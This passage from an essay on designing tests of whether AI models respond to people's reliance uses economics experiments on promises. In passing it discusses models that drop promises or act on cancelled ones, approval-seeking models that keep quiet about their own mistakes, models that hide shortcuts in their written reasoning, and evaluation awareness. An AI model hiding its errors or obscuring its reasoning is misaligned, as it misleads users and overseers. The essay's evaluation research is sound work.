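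In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied the recipient's expectation while leaving the promise in place. After the messages, a random device determined whether the decider would be able to pay the recipient. Both players knew whether the chance was five in six or one in six, but only the decider learned the outcome. Deciders who had made a promise and were able to pay gave an average of $7.08, out of a possible $12, when the chance had been high and $6.48 when it had been low. Without a promise, the difference was not statistically significant. Expectations therefore seem to matter, but only slightly, and mainly to people who helped to create them.

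### What people do when others have more to lose

Later experiments varied reliance itself. In *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In* (2020), Stone and Stremitzer let recipients invest between 0 and 6 units after the players had exchanged promises. The investment didn't affect the decider's payoff. If the decider cooperated, the recipient did best by investing 1 unit. Each further unit only increased what the recipient would lose if the decider didn't cooperate. The more the recipient had invested, the more likely the decider was to keep their promise. Recipients foresaw this and invested more than was otherwise worthwhile, to make the promise harder to break.

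This is good evidence that people respond to reliance. But if an AI model takes more care when users say they are depending on it, users will learn to say so whether or not it is true. Stone and Stremitzer's recipients had to risk real money to show their reliance, whereas a user can claim reliance in a prompt without risking anything. A test should therefore include users who say they are relying on the model when the rest of what they have written does not fit that claim, to see whether the model responds to the reliance itself or just to the claim.

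*Promise keeping and reliance damage* (Sengupta and Vanberg, 2022) reports an experiment that varied both how much a person would lose by relying on someone who let her down and whether she would find out. Ann decides whether to rely on Bob, who can send her a message first. If she relies on him, he can split €17 almost equally or keep most of it. A coin toss then determines whether Ann would have received €3 or €7 by not relying on him. Bob sees the result before he decides, so he knows how much relying on him will cost Ann if he lets her down. Ann didn't know the result when she chose, so Bob can't infer from it how much she trusted him.

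When Ann would later learn what she had given up, 36% of Bobs chose the fair split if she had given up €3, and 55% did if she had given up €7. When she would never learn it, 59% and 50% did, and the difference was not significant. Sengupta and Vanberg conclude that people want to avoid causing regret, rather than loss itself.

This is the penalty tracker's pattern in the invented table. It would be unfair to say the Bobs cared only about penalties, since Ann had no way to punish them. They may have wanted to spare her a painful discovery. If so, on Jones's account, her loss would have mattered to them mainly as a sign of how she would feel. The evidence is not strong, because each version of the experiment had only nine groups of six people, and the Bobs were much fairer in one version than in the other even when Ann had given up only €3. Still, it suggests that many people might show no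 effect in the two bottom rows, so a model that showed none there would not necessarily be worse than they are.

A promise and a person's reliance may count separately. Beswick (2016), in *Harvard Law School's Private Law Workshop*, reports a study in which Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer gave about 780 people imagined cases to consider. Participants regarded both the promise itself and another person's reliance as binding, and the two effects were additive. A test of AI should therefore also vary whether the agent has committed to doing the job. If only the commitment affects its behaviour, the agent fits Hawley's account better than Jones's.

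Partner-switching is easy with AI agents. One agent promises a user that it will check the figures, and the researcher then passes the job to a second agent that can read the conversation. If the second agent takes as much care as the first would have, it is responding either to the user's reliance or to the standing request, and the version of the test without reliance can show which. If it takes less care, the promise mattered because it was the agent's own. An agent usually knows what it has promised from the text it is given, so the researcher may only have to change the name beside the promise to switch partners.

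### When plans change

In the tests so far, the agent makes only one decision. Reliance can also change during a job, and an agent that responds to reliance should notice the change.

Suppose an agent has promised to book Alice a room, which will take some effort. Alice then mentions to a colleague in the same chat that she has found somewhere else to meet. She has not released the agent from its promise, but she no longer seems to be relying on it. On Hawley's account the agent is still committed to booking the room, while on Jones's account it has lost its main reason to do so. The best response is probably to ask Alice. An agent that books the room without asking is responding to the promise, and one that stops without telling her is responding to the change in her reliance, unless it has just forgotten.

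Agents forget promises often enough to spoil this test. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, when there was no policy on who could cancel a promise, Llama-3.1-8B dropped uncancelled promises in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Luna did so in 36%. A researcher needs to subtract this baseline before treating an agent's inaction as a response to what Alice said.

The same experiments included the reverse case, in which Alice cancelled her request and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead after all. Without a policy, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in at least 67% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. Those five seem to have followed the latest instruction without asking whether anyone still needed the room. Reminding agents whom they had promised did not stop them from carrying out promises that Alice had cancelled, and it made three of the four models tested this way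 do so more often. Telling agents whether the promise was still owed did help.

### When the agent cannot deliver

People sometimes rely on a system for something it cannot do. For example, a user asks a chatbot for a packing list and adds that they have switched off their alarm because the chatbot will wake them at five for their flight. The chatbot can't do that, so if it only supplies the list, the user will miss the flight even though the chatbot answered their question perfectly.

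The researcher can compare this user with one who has the same mistaken belief but has set two alarms. An accurate system might correct both. One that responds to reliance should at least always correct the first user, and should put the correction where that user will see it. The test bears on what Jones calls rich trustworthiness, which requires people to correct those who count on them for the wrong things, and on Hawley's account, because saying nothing may create a commitment that the chatbot cannot meet. The test also needs some cases where the user's reliance is well placed, since otherwise a model could pass by telling everyone not to depend on it.

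An agent may also discover halfway through a job that it is going to fail. Suppose a teacher has asked for handouts by six, the print shop closes at five, and at three the agent finds that one of the files is missing. If it tells the teacher at ten past three, they can look for the file or plan a different lesson, but at half past five it is too late for either. A success rate counts both cases as failures. On Hawley's account, both also leave the commitment unfulfilled, unless the teacher releases the agent after the early warning. Jones's account separates them, because only the agent that warns early takes account of what the teacher's plan depends on. A test should measure whether the warning comes while it is still useful, and whether it comes sooner for a teacher with no spare handouts than for one with plenty.

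What an agent does after a failure bears most directly on Clark's norm of ownership, under which people who offer a reason to rely on them accept responsibility for the result. A test should examine what the agent does when it discovers a mistake of its own that the user has not noticed. This reveals more than an apology, which a model can produce whenever a user complains. A system that seeks approval has an incentive to keep quiet, whereas one that responds to reliance will tell the user and try to repair the damage that matters to them. If the agent failed to print a teacher's handouts before a lesson, printing them afterwards would complete the original task, but the teacher may now need a short summary to send to the class. On Kelp and Simion's account, such repair counts towards trustworthiness only if the agent's function or some other norm requires it.

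### Imitation, training and recognition

A model could pass many of these tests by imitation. Its training text contains many stories in which someone relies on the hero and the hero does not let them down. A model that has learned this pattern might take more care with a desperate parent because that is how such stories usually go.

A test can address the worry that a model is only imitating by separating reliance from the way people usually express it. Suppose one user pleads for help with a quiz they are doing for fun. Another sends a dry request to convert pounds to kilograms, and only an attached file shows that a nurse will use the result to set a dose. A model that imitates stories will respond to the pleading. If a model responds to the nurse's reliance, and does so across many unfamiliar cases, the objection that it is only imitating becomes much weaker. On a functional reading,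 a model that imitates responding to reliance in a sufficiently general way does respond to it. Children also learn much of this by copying others.

Training to the test is a harder problem. Once researchers publish scenarios, developers can reward models for doing well on them. The models might acquire the disposition to respond to being relied upon, or they might just learn to be careful whenever a grant budget appears. Researchers can keep some scenarios private and write new ones for each model. They can also test kinds of reliance that the training did not cover, such as reliance by another AI agent or by someone outside the conversation.

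Evaluation awareness can distort the result in either direction. A model that expects a grader may take extra care, while one that concludes that the applicant does not exist may show no reliance effect, even if it would have been careful with a real one.

One solution is to make the reliance real but keep the possible harm small. Economists pay their participants, so the recipient in a trust game loses real money if the decider keeps it. Researchers could likewise give people a small bonus that depends on the accuracy of a model's work, and truthfully tell the model so. Letting a person miss a dose of medicine for an experiment would be wrong, but losing a two-pound bonus does little harm. But how a model behaves when two pounds are at stake may poorly predict how it behaves when a patient's health is at stake.

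### Written reasoning and internal evidence

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts does not settle the matter. The reasoning may say that the applicant needs a correct budget tonight, which looks like the model's reason for checking the salaries. But that sentence may have no influence on what the model does, and the real influence may not appear in the text.

Training could widen this gap. A model penalised for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning might learn to mention them less without taking fewer of them. Similarly, a model rewarded for mentioning users' needs in its reasoning might mention them more often but check no more budgets than before.

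Scoring the reasoning more finely would still not show whether it affects what the model does. Shi and colleagues used a five-point scale for models that departed from their announcements, running from no mention of the announcement to explicit strategic thinking about it. A similar scale could record whether a model mentions someone's reliance, treats it as a reason or weighs it against the effort of the check. Those scores would help researchers choose which cases to examine. To test whether the words matter, researchers have to change them, for example by deleting the sentence about the applicant from the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model then skips the check more often, the sentence had some effect. If nothing changes, the model may still have taken the applicant's situation from the original request.

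Interpretability researchers could, in principle, apply the factorial design to the activity inside the model. They would look for one pattern of activity that appears when someone is relying on the answer and another that appears when the user is likely to approve of it, then suppress each in turn. If suppressing the first removed the reliance effect and suppressing the second left it intact, that would be good evidence that the model was not treating reliance as a sign of approval. No test of conduct alone could give such direct evidence.

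Such a result would still need careful interpretation, because suppressing a pattern may disturb other things the model does. The model might miss the error only because it could no longer compare the figures properly. Internal evidence can support or cast doubt on the findings of behavioural tests, but it cannot replace those tests.

Internal evidence also depends on behavioural tests. To find a pattern for reliance, researchers have to show the model examples with and without reliance. If the examples with reliance also sound more urgent, the researchers may have found a pattern for urgency and mislabelled it.

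### Whether behaviour could ever settle it

Some sceptics would not accept any of this as proof, because they think a system that passed every test might still be processing text about people's needs without taking those needs as reasons. The usual reply is that we also judge people by their behaviour, since we can't observe their motives directly. We call a friend trustworthy if they do what we rely on them to do even when it is inconvenient, warn us when they can't, and admit mistakes we would never have found.

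The reply is only partly right, because we know more about a friend than how they behave. They have a body and brain like ours and grew up depending on other people, so we have some reason to think that similar conduct has similar causes. A model learned to produce such conduct from human descriptions of it. A kind act is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a friend.

On the other hand, a researcher can run experiments on a model that nobody can run on a friend. The researcher can repeat the same situation a thousand times, removing the reliance in half of the runs, without the model remembering any of them. We usually judge people from a few occasions on which many motives would have led to the same behavior. Vanberg needed 192 students and an elaborate procedure to separate two of those motives, and even then could compare only averages across people. With a model, the researcher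 can add or remove each reason and record how that one system responds.

How much this evidence can settle depends on what taking something as a reason requires. On the functional reading, a large reliance effect that persisted despite secrecy, disapproval and moderate temptation, across many unfamiliar cases, would be strong evidence that a model met Jones's condition, and internal evidence could make it stronger. On the experiential reading, the same results would leave the main question open, because none of the tests measures whether the model experiences anything when it sees that someone needs it.

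Failures are easier to interpret than successes. A model may check the budget in nearly every run when the applicant will hear from the auditor, but hardly ever when they won't, even though it has clearly registered that they are about to submit the file. If it does this across many different jobs, it is not giving enough weight to people's reliance on it, whether or not it has experiences.
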